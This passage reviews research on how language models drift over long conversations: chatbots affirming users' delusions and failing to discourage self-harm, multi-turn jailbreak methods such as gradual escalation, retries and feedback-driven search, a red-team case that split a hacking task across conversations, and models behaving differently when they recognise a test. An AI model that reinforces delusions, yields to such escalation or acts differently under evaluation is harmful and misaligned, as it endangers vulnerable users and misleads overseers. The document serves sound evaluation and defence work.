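Researchers can safely vary a model's input. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from real conversations with 18 users who had experienced delusions, and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply in each. The preceding conversation always came from the original transcript, so a model never had to respond to the consequences of its own earlier answers.

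All the newer models produced fewer delusional replies than the original chatbots, whose rate was 86%. Much of the improvement could be due to the researchers selecting stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of those conversations, its rate was only 50%, which is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 did much better than that, at 16%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Grok 4.20 did worse, at 64% and 70%.

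Longer histories made several behaviours worse. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis, every 100 added messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, after accounting for how often the earlier replies had been delusional. Longer histories had no clear effect on sycophancy or on giving help with self-harm or violence.

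Reasoning before answering made little difference. Qwen3.5's written reasoning sometimes treated a conversation as fiction or role-play, which could justify a reply that a vulnerable user might take literally. In one case, the model wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive.

When a model plays the user, both sides of the conversation can change. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-nano imitate Reddit users, based on five of each person's posts, and talk to one of three models for 34 turns. Some of these Reddit users had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality, while others had never posted in mental health forums. Delusion-related language increased in the first group's simulated conversations and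 stayed level or decreased in the second's.

Because GPT-5-nano wrote the simulated users' messages, some of the increase could be its own drift toward the style of the posts. The score may also partly reflect the subject of a conversation, since the researchers trained it to distinguish posts in one set of forums from posts in another. However, the increase was much smaller when the chatbot adjusted its replies according to the current score, so its replies did affect the outcome, at least for these simulated users.

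### Toward the default, the user's view or harm

A model can move toward its default, toward the user's view or toward harm, and one of these changes can happen without the others. The fictional characters refused more unsafe requests as they moved toward the default, but only because the default already refused more of them. In Li and colleagues' test, a model that took on its partner's instruction to be cheerful or speak French moved toward its partner without doing any harm. The same tendency is dangerous when the model is talking to someone who believes that strangers are watching them.

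In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested these differences by sending 15 models the same 30 scripted messages, one a day. The messages came from an invented user who progressed from mild odd experiences to psychotic beliefs. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as signs of a mental health problem.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 by day 6. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took at least 21 days. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. These four offered more emotional support as the user got worse, but still treated the beliefs as ordinary topics.

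The models that rejected the user's view did not all give the same advice. GPT-5.1 Instant identified the problem on day 7 and consistently treated it as a clinical matter from day 21, but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break on 28 of the 30 days, but the raters saw little emotional support in its replies. Sterna and colleagues consider both patterns potentially harmful, because the first may keep an unwell person talking to a chatbot and the second may leave them without support.

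Each model had only one conversation, so chance could have affected the exact days. The script also became more alarming as it grew longer, so the effect of length cannot be separated from that of the user's condition. And because the user's messages were fixed, the model's replies could neither help the user nor make things worse.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations with and without delusional content as the user's distress increases. The choice of model was the strongest predictor of a safety failure. When distress was mild, delusional content made the models more likely to intervene overall. But in smaller open models such as OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, it sharply reduced interventions and shifted responses from sympathizing with the user's feelings to agreeing with the delusion.

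## Multi-turn jailbreaks

Unlike the users in those conversations, the user in a multi-turn jailbreak is trying to get a forbidden answer and chooses each message to move the chatbot closer to giving it. Researchers measure these attempts by their success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the target model complied, according to a judge that is usually another model.

There are three main explanations for why such attacks work. One is gradual escalation, in which a model accepts a request because it has already accepted slightly milder ones. Another is length, since a long conversation might weaken a model's safeguards whatever it contains. The third is the number of tries. A model's replies are partly random, so every extra reply is another chance of a harmful one. A typical attack escalates, lengthens the conversation and collects more replies at once, so we can't tell from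 its success alone which of these mattered.

A controlled study changes escalation, conversation length or repeated tries one at a time. Researchers can isolate escalation by comparing the same earlier messages in rising and shuffled order. They can isolate length by keeping the final request and varying the amount of harmless conversation before it. They can isolate repeated tries by sending the same request in many new conversations, where no reply can influence the next. The judge and the total number of replies have to stay the same throughout.

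Comparing long attacks with short ones is misleading because an attack ends when it succeeds. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, ran 7,525 attacks with a limit of eight turns, and about 70% succeeded. The successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average, while the failed ones used all eight. A classifier given measurements of each conversation's path could tell successes from failures with a score of 0.991, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it was given only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, its score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Only 22% of the attacks in this longer group succeeded, which isn't evidence that length protects a model, since the easier attacks had already succeeded and dropped out of the group.

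### Escalation compared with persistence

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 attack methods in *SoK* and tried to separate the effect of escalation from that of conversation length. They put the same harmful requests to four models in three ways. The direct approach was to ask once. The persistent approach was to repeat the request with minor rewording after each refusal, which made the conversation about as long as an escalating one. The escalating approach was to start with safe, related topics and gradually move to more sensitive ones. The table shows the success rates in percent.

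| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 34 | 43 | 12 | 5 |
| Persistent | 37 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Escalating | 96 | 82 | 71 | 44 |

Persistence raised the success rate of the direct request by at most 6 percentage points, and escalation raised it by at least 39. A longer conversation with more requests therefore could not account for most of the effect.

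However, persistence is a poor test of the effect of either conversation length or the number of tries. If Llama-3 had an independent 34% chance of complying each time, three tries would have succeeded 71% of the time, yet persistence reached only 37%. Some requests may have had almost no chance of succeeding, however often the researchers repeated them. The refusals also stayed in the context, where they could have made further refusals more likely, just as models tend to repeat other patterns in their own output. Starting a new conversation for each try would have avoided this. A fairer test of length would fill the context with something other than refusals.

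In a second experiment, Li and colleagues varied the sequence of earlier questions, each rated for how malicious it was. The questions became steadily more malicious, stayed mild throughout, or covered the same range of ratings as the escalating sequence but in shuffled order. All three sequences had the same number of turns. The table shows the percentage of final harmful requests that succeeded.

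| Model | Escalating | Constant | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna-13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama-3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |

The escalating order did best or tied for best with every model, averaging 89%, compared with 77% for the constant order and 60% for the shuffled one. But its advantage over constant mild questions was large only for Llama-3 and Gemma, and the attacks worked on the two Vicuna models without escalation. The comparison with the shuffled order isolates the effect of order better, because the questions were equally malicious overall. Even there, most of the average difference comes from the Vicuna models and Llama-3. Shuffling may also have lowered the average in another way, since an openly malicious question near the start could cause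 a refusal that then stays in the context.

### How much the earlier conversation matters

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed attacks much further, to a depth of 101. Nearly all replies were safe in the opening turns, but the share of safe replies began to fall around depth 3 or 4 and was roughly 45% by depth 11. Beyond depths of 30 to 40, a classifier rated the simulated attacker's messages as safe more often than it did the model's replies. The wording of the latest message therefore does not fully explain the unsafe replies. Accumulated context may not be the only other cause, because an innocent-looking message can still refer back to a harmful goal.

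The earlier messages seem to change how a model processes the final request. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) compared models' internal activity when they saw a whole escalating conversation and when they saw only its last message. With the whole conversation, the activity during a harmful answer was closer to the activity for benign text than for harmful text, which would help explain why the model does not refuse. But removing the earlier messages removes both the escalation and the length, so the comparison can't show which one caused the change.

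Much of the conversation history may be unnecessary once the attacker has found messages that work. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed the earliest messages from successful attacks and replayed the rest in new conversations, where the target model wrote new replies. For 111 five-turn attacks, the shortest replay that matched the original's result used 51% of the messages on average. More than half of the two-turn attacks needed only the final message.

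The earlier messages may still have helped the attacker discover the later ones. The estimate could also be too low, because Wei and colleagues counted the shortest replay that worked, and a short replay can work by luck. Even so, if length itself were the main cause, cutting the conversation in half should have weakened the attack more.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern in *MultiBreak*. The advantage of multi-turn attacks over single messages grew as the number of turns rose from two to six. But their multi-turn attacks had already passed a test of effectiveness, and a different system had written the single messages, so the gap may reflect better attacks as well as more turns.

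### What more tries can do

Suppose a request has a 10% chance of success each time and the tries are independent. The chance that all ten fail is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so at least one succeeds 65% of the time. For $K$ tries with a success probability of $p$ each, the formula is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

An attack can therefore look much stronger than another simply because it had more tries.

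Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repetition alone. They gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak technique, and none succeeded on a single try. They then sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request. At least one answer counted as a success for every request when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, and for half of the requests when it also assessed how specific and convincing the answers were.

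That is a large effect without escalation or a growing conversation, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. Taking the best of many answers also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of harmless answers and graded all 100 answers to each request, it would report a false success for 63% of requests.

The simple formula also overstates the benefit of repetition when some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average chance is still 10%, but after ten tries the attacker has succeeded on only 45% of requests, and no number of tries will raise this above 50%.

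Real results show the same slowdown. In one of Song and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 68% of the time with one try, 91% with five and 94% with ten. If every attack had the same 68% chance on each independent try, 99.7% would have succeeded within five tries. The judge in this test agreed with human raters on 93% of the answers they checked, so its errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

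Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this variation into a formula. They assumed that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries $N$, the share of requests that have still not succeeded is then approximately

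$$\text{share remaining} \approx C N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is smaller when more requests have a success probability close to zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, doubling the number of tries removes about 24% of the remaining failures. If every request had the same 10% chance, going from ten tries to twenty would remove 65%.

Rankings can also change with the number of tries. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one method did worse than another on one try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore warns against treating success after one try, several tries and several turns as points on a single scale of robustness.

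### Search budgets and judges

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the number of tries and the choice of judge affect published results. The researchers ran five existing attack methods on 159 harmful requests. With a generous budget, each method kept its original settings and could have up to 50 exchanges with the target. With a limited budget, it had at most ten and could not restart after failing. The researchers also compared each method's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The table gives success rates against GPT-4o in percent.

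| Method | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half with the smaller budget, so much of its apparent strength came from extra search. The success rates of Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door, which both rely on gradual escalation, changed much less.

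The choice of judge mattered more for Foot-in-the-Door, which Li and colleagues also used as the escalating method in their four-model comparison. It reached 71% against GPT-4o there, but only 17.6% here when three judges had to agree. A lenient judge could also raise the scores for direct and persistent requests, but it might favour escalation in particular if it accepts answers to the milder questions along the way. The size of escalation's advantage is therefore uncertain until someone repeats Li and colleagues' comparison with stricter judges.

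Crescendo's results are stronger evidence that escalation works. It succeeded 67% of the time with both the limited budget and the three judges, and under these conditions it was the best method on three of the four target models. But it also writes each message in response to the model's latest reply, so its success reflects both escalation and adaptation. X-Teaming, which adapts in the same way, came second on those three models and first on GPT-5.

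Averages can also hide large differences between kinds of attack. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that authorise payments, 130 of about 36,000 multi-turn attacks succeeded at the middle difficulty levels, compared with 10 of about 38,000 single-turn attacks. One family of attacks accounted for 112 of the 130, and extra turns made little difference for other kinds of attack.

### Disturbing the attacker's feedback

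Many automated attacks use a judge model to score each reply and then revise the next message according to the score. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that makes these scores unreliable by rewriting the target model's reply before the attacker sees it. The rewrite keeps the meaning but changes the wording so that the attacker's judge tends to rate the reply as more harmful than it is.

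The defence reduced the average success rate of five multi-turn attack methods against GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best existing defence in the main comparison, a filter that checks individual messages, reduced it only to 40.4%. Gong and colleagues judged success from the model's original replies, so the rewriting could not make a harmful answer look like a failed attack.

Some of the improvement came from attacks that stopped early because a false score indicated that they had succeeded. When the researchers made X-Teaming continue regardless, its success rate was 30.8%, compared with 17.0% when it could stop and 73.0% without the defence. Misleadingly low scores also reduced its success rate, to 34.8%, so the attack evidently needs accurate feedback.

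The defence also reduced the success rates of two methods that search for a single effective message, from 64% to 30% and from 80% to 36%. These methods do not build up a conversation with the target, so feedback can help an attacker even when the context does not escalate.

The defence lowered GPT-4's average score on a test of ordinary conversations from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, although the rewriting may have misled that test's judge too. Gong and colleagues expect the defence to fail against an attacker who prepares the messages on another model and does not need feedback from the protected one.

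### Why success does not reveal an attractor

An attacker who keeps the attempts that make progress and revises the others is selecting for escalation. This can move a conversation in a direction the model would not take alone. Suppose each reply has a 30% chance of making the conversation one step more harmful and otherwise makes it one step less harmful. Without selection, the conversation will become four steps less harmful on average over ten turns.

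Suppose the attacker can try each turn up to three times and keeps the first reply that is more harmful. The chance of getting a more harmful reply in a given turn rises to $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. The conversation then becomes about three steps more harmful over ten turns, even though the model's own tendency has not changed. The experiment in which market rules selected copies of Claude worked similarly, as did the loop that made tweets more toxic by revising them for engagement.

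A successful jailbreak therefore shows that a model can reach a harmful state under pressure. For that state to be an attractor, the model would have to approach it from many starting points without anyone steering the conversation. The evidence from unsteered conversations is mixed. Models playing fictional characters became less willing to answer unsafe requests over 100 rounds of fixed questions, but longer conversation histories made some models worse at responding to users in distress.

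Distance from the starting point is also an unreliable sign of an attack. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared 750 escalating attacks with 132 ordinary conversations, each with three user messages. The ordinary conversations scored higher on a measure of drift from the first message because their topics varied more. An attacker pursuing one goal may stay close to the original subject while the requests become more dangerous.

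Researchers could test whether a harmful state is stable by ending the pressure partway through an attack and continuing with neutral messages. Qwen partially recovered after playing a broker of inside information, which suggests that such a state does not always last.

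## Testing models over long interactions

Single-message tests cannot detect drift, because nothing has built up in the context. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how different the results of a longer test can be. It scores models' responses to users who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm in two ways: the share of single messages that got a harmless reply, and the share of conversations in which the model responded appropriately throughout.

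| Model | Single messages | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.41% | 64% (±14) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.48% | 76% (±12) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.58% | 94% (±7) |

The three models performed almost identically on single messages, with differences within the margin of error. Over whole conversations, Opus 4.6 failed 36% of the time and Mythos Preview failed 6%.

The gap between the two columns doesn't measure drift alone, because the tests differ in more than length. One bad reply fails a whole conversation, so a conversation has more chances to fail. The rubrics also differ. Anthropic had revised its conversation graders to catch late referrals to crisis services, which can't occur in a test with only one reply, and language that validated a user's reluctance to seek help. The conversations may also be harder than the single messages. Anthropic warns against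 comparing conversation scores even between risk areas, because rubrics and difficulty vary.

A rough calculation suggests that extra chances to fail don't fully explain the lower score. If Opus 4.6 had failed each reply independently at its single-message rate of 0.59%, its score would have taken about 75 replies to fall to 64%. Unless the conversations were about that long, something else also lowered the score, though it could have been a stricter rubric or harder cases.

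*Pigeonholing* (2026) tests models on the same problems with and without earlier mistakes in the context. It reports the rank correlation between a model's accuracy on each problem with and without the mistakes, where 1 means that the problems kept the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relationship. With two earlier wrong answers in the context, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For some models, then, accuracy on a problem in isolation poorly predicts accuracy after earlier mistakes. A low correlation can also arise if the mistakes make nearly every problem equally hard.

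### Newer system cards

The gap remained in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The card also compares the models with and without the standing instructions used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. The first two columns give scores without those instructions.

| Model | Single messages | Whole conversations | Whole conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
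| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (±14) | not available |

Mythos 5 has the highest score on single messages and the lowest on conversations, although the margins of error for conversations overlap. Adding the claude.ai instructions raised Fable 5.1's conversation score from 60% to 94%, so testing the bare model may reveal little about how a product built on it behaves, and vice versa.

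Most of these scores are far below the 94% for Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic changes its tests between cards, so the drop does not establish that newer models are worse. However, in its June card, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Anthropic's policy experts found more direct evidence of drift when they read the September transcripts across many risk areas. Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Differences between rubrics can't explain a change within a single conversation.

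### How a small risk adds up

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one harmful reply in 50 turns is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 0.395$$

The model would therefore fail in 39.5% of 50-turn conversations without drifting at all.

To allow for drift, let $h_t$ be the risk at turn $t$ among conversations that have not yet failed. Statisticians call this the hazard. The chance of getting through $T$ turns without a failure is

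$$S(T) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

This formula holds whether or not turns are independent. The mistake is to assume that every $h_t$ equals the risk measured at the start.

Assuming that the risk of failure per turn stays constant is too optimistic if drift raises the risk. Suppose the risk is 0.2% per turn for the first ten turns and 2% per turn for the next 40. Someone who tested only the first ten turns would predict failure in 9.5% of 50-turn conversations, but 56% would fail. The assumption is too pessimistic if conversations settle into a harmless routine after ten turns. If the risk is 1% per turn until then and zero afterward, 9.6% of conversations fail, rather than the 39.5% predicted from a constant risk.

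The hazard can also fall without any conversation becoming safer, because the riskiest conversations tend to fail first and drop out, leaving the safer ones. The same happens with jailbreak requests of unequal difficulty.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) took questions that nine models had answered correctly and sent up to eight follow-up messages challenging the answer, for instance by appealing to experts or emotions. The risk of a model changing its answer rose sharply when a user message differed greatly in meaning from the previous one. A large total change in meaning over the conversation seemed to protect the model, and Li and colleagues interpret this as adaptation. Alternatively, the conversations that lasted may have been the ones in which the model was never likely to change its answer. Models also changed their answers soonest in the quarter of conversations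 with the most total change, after a median of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

Sinha and colleagues give a formula for how long a model can continue at a constant accuracy $p$ per step before its chance of a perfect record falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% chance of making no errors, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. In their running-sum test, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, yet its chance of a perfect record fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same drop, but the model's accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

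### Starting points, runs and stopping rules

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot becomes less likely to direct a distressed user to outside help as a conversation goes on. The developer needs to test many different opening situations, because results from one may not hold for others, and to run each one several times with different random seeds, because runs from the same opening can end differently by chance.

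Extra runs are not a substitute for extra openings. If each of the openings has $m$ runs, and results from the same opening have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ conversations provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Anthropic's September test of influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online, used 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If the correlation were 0.3, those 160 conversations would be worth about 43 independent ones. Using 160 scenarios once each would give a more precise average, but would not separate the effect of the scenario from chance.

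The developer should set the maximum length of a conversation in advance and state what else can end it. These rules can change the result. When copies of Claude Opus 4 were free to leave, they stopped before reaching the spiritual phase. Stopping at the first failure saves money, but then the developer can't see whether the model recovers.

The task must also stay equally difficult throughout. To keep it so, the developer could copy each conversation at turns 1, 10, 25 and 50, then send the same test message to every copy. Because the message goes only to the copies, it can't affect later turns of the original conversation.

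An experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows why constant difficulty matters. In each of 20 runs, Qwen3-8B processed 400 short records, one per message. For each record it wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The hazard for errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

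But some duplicates in the second half repeated codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could hardly happen near the start. When codes were repeated after only 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it was not getting worse at the same task. It did become more likely to call a new code a duplicate, making this error once in the first half and 39 times in the second, but by then it had seen many more codes that it could confuse with the new one.

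### Controls for retries, length and the partner

The controls for repeated tries and length in jailbreak studies also work for ordinary conversations. If a set of 50 comparable messages, each sent in a new conversation, produces at least one harmful reply as often as a 50-turn conversation does, this comparison gives no evidence of drift.

Suppose a model fails a test message 2% of the time in a new conversation, 5% of the time after harmless text as long as the real conversation, and 15% of the time after the real conversation. Length would then account for about 3 percentage points of the increase, and the content of the conversation for about 10.

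Even harmless text can affect the results, however. In Serval's experiment, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps without added text. When a block of irrelevant text came before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but its accuracy on the codes and sums showed no clear change. A developer who used only that filler and looked only at the count would greatly overestimate the general effect of length. Using more than one kind of filler and measuring more than one behaviour is safer.

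To separate the effect of the model's own replies from that of the user's messages, the developer can keep the messages and replace the replies with good ones, much as Sinha and colleagues did when they corrected the earlier answers in their transcripts. If the failure rate falls, the model's replies were contributing to it. Serval did the opposite by adding 10 to one of the model's counts partway through, and the error persisted in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

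The partner can also cause drift. Running the same openings in self-play, with other models and with a scripted user would show which changes occur with every partner. A script sends identical messages to every model, but those messages can stop fitting the conversation. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a scripted "yes" becomes incoherent if the model asks a different question from the one in the script.

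### What to report

A survival curve shows when conversations fail, which the average score at the end of a conversation does not. It plots the share of conversations that have not yet failed at each turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), for example, tests models over ten turns and counts a conversation as failed the first time its safety score, on a scale from −3 to 3, drops below 2.

Conversations that end without a failure might have failed if they had continued, so the failure rate has to be estimated with that in mind. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail by turn 10, and another 40 end there for unrelated reasons. Of the remaining 50, five fail by turn 20. Only 15 of the original 100 failed, but the estimated chance of failing by turn 20 is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 19%, because the 40 that ended early never reached the later turns. This method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that conversations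 don't end early for reasons related to their risk of failure. If simulated users tend to leave just as the replies are getting worse, it will underestimate that risk.

Survival curves can be hard to compare across many models, so *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports the area under the curve up to the 20-step limit. This is the average number of steps before the event, counting runs without one as 20. However, two models can have the same average even if one fails early in a few runs and the other fails late in many. Serval adds that a survival curve slopes downward whether the risk is constant or rising, so a report should also give the hazard at different stages.

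Time to first failure also leaves out what happens afterwards. With irrelevant text before every record, Serval's hazard of a first counting error was 0.7% per step on one of the two machines used. Yet 63% of its counts in those runs were wrong, because it rarely recovered after its first mistake. A complete report would include the score at every turn and the share of failed conversations that recovered.

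The spread across runs matters for the same reason. An average safety score of 90 out of 100 could mean that every conversation scored 90, or that nine in ten scored 100 and the rest scored zero. If all the zeros came from conversations that began the same way, the developer has a specific problem to fix.

### Simulated users

Most long tests need a model to play the user, because people are slow and expensive, and some conversations would be unsafe for them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely these simulated users resemble people. It compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, carried out with an AI agent.

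The simulated users were too cooperative. They tended to give all the relevant information at once, and when the agent made a mistake they adapted without complaint, whereas people objected. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users, and four models trained to imitate people scored between 47 and 67.

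The error can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so a developer can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated and human users also exposed different kinds of failure.

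Simulated users can also drift. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists role drift among the known faults of these simulations, along with wordiness and inconsistent goals. When models played students with ADHD, the visible symptoms faded to less than a third of their initial level over 28 turns. If a simulated user's symptoms faded in the same way during a test about suicide, the later messages would be easier to answer safely, and the tested model could appear stable or even improving.

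In Anthropic's 2026 conversation tests, experts wrote each simulated user's persona, goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages. Using the same simulator for every tested model makes the scores easier to compare. But in open-ended self-play, two copies of Opus 4.6 usually ended up exchanging single emoji, so the simulator has strong tendencies of its own. Detailed instructions probably suppress these tendencies, and repeating some conversations with another developer's model as the simulator would test this.

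Anthropic itself declined to draw a firm conclusion from a separate September test of automated influence campaigns, partly because the targets were simulated.

### Judges and models that recognise a test

A judge that scores every reply has many chances to make a mistake, so it may wrongly fail a long conversation in which every reply was safe. A judge that reads the whole transcript once avoids this problem, but it may overlook one bad reply among 50. The earlier discussion may also influence its score, as seems to have happened when GPT-3.5 overrated the college essays it had been helping to revise.

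Zhou and colleagues found that models also rated customer-service conversations more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. To check a judge on long transcripts, researchers could insert known failures at different points and count how many it finds. If people check only a random sample of replies, they might miss the problem, because most replies are safe and many come early.

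The scoring rules can also create false patterns. Serval's original program recorded only one type of error per line and gave counting errors priority over addition errors, so it stopped recording addition errors once the model had lost count. Serval replaced it with a program that scored each part of the line separately.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its alignment results. OpenAI searches the model's written reasoning for passages about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This can miss cases, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra could control the content of its written reasoning better than its predecessor.

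Long conversations might give the model more clues that it is being tested. If it recognised the test halfway through and became more careful, the trajectory would look like a natural recovery. Basing tests on real conversations could reduce these clues. OpenAI does this for some of its safety tests, but it selects difficult cases that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates on these tests do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

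### Automated auditing

In automated auditing, one model converses with the model being tested, adapts to its replies and looks for failures. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model as the auditor and another as the judge. Other tools test for a single risk. Anthropic's automated attacker for cybersecurity, for example, can send the tested model up to 400 requests, see which ones the safeguards block, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. In September, Anthropic ran it eight times against each model.

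This tool avoids some of the problems with judges because a program can check the result of each task, such as whether the attacker encrypted a set of files on a test machine. No such check exists for whether a model has encouraged a delusion. The attacker can also go back and keep only the attempts that make progress, so the test does not show whether the model would drift into a failure without being steered. Researchers studying drift could instead go back to one point and continue from it many times, without selecting among the results.

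For its multi-turn attacks, OpenAI plots the model's pass rate against the number of attempts allowed. With $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The plot is more informative than a single success rate.

Even a good test of individual conversations can miss harm spread across several of them. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1's safeguards for Anthropic, spending about 74 hours and sending more than 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, its testers split a hacking task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed individually. Four of these sessions eventually produced a working exploit, always with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. In one of the four, Fable 5.1 had written some components in separate new conversations. Scoring each conversation by itself would probably have found nothing wrong.

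### Cost and the limits of short tests

Long tests are expensive because the model has to process the earlier conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the model processes 500 at the first turn, 1,000 at the second and 25,000 at the fiftieth. The total is

$$500 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 50) = 637{,}500$$

Fifty separate exchanges of the same size would need only 25,000. Doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the total, although storing and reusing earlier calculations can reduce the computation needed. The turns must also happen one after another, so extra computers can run more conversations at once but can't finish a single conversation much sooner.

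More precise estimates require more conversations. With 45 independent conversations, a score of 64% would have a margin of about ±14 points. Reducing the margin to ±5 would take about 350. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of conversations fail, a developer would need about 300 in a row without a failure. At 50 turns each, those 300 conversations would use roughly 190 million tokens, not counting the simulated user, the judge or any of the controls.

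One way to reduce the amount of testing is to run shorter conversations and extrapolate. Perez and colleagues did this with some success when they predicted step 50 of their chains from the first ten steps. But extrapolation works only if the same process continues. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a test of following instructions for up to 50 turns, MiniMax-M2 initially did about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its results dropped sharply after ten turns, and by turn 15 it was no better than the weaker models, so a ten-turn test would have wrongly grouped it with the stronger ones. One compromise is to run many conversations of moderate length and fewer very long ones, which can show whether the trend from the shorter conversations continues.
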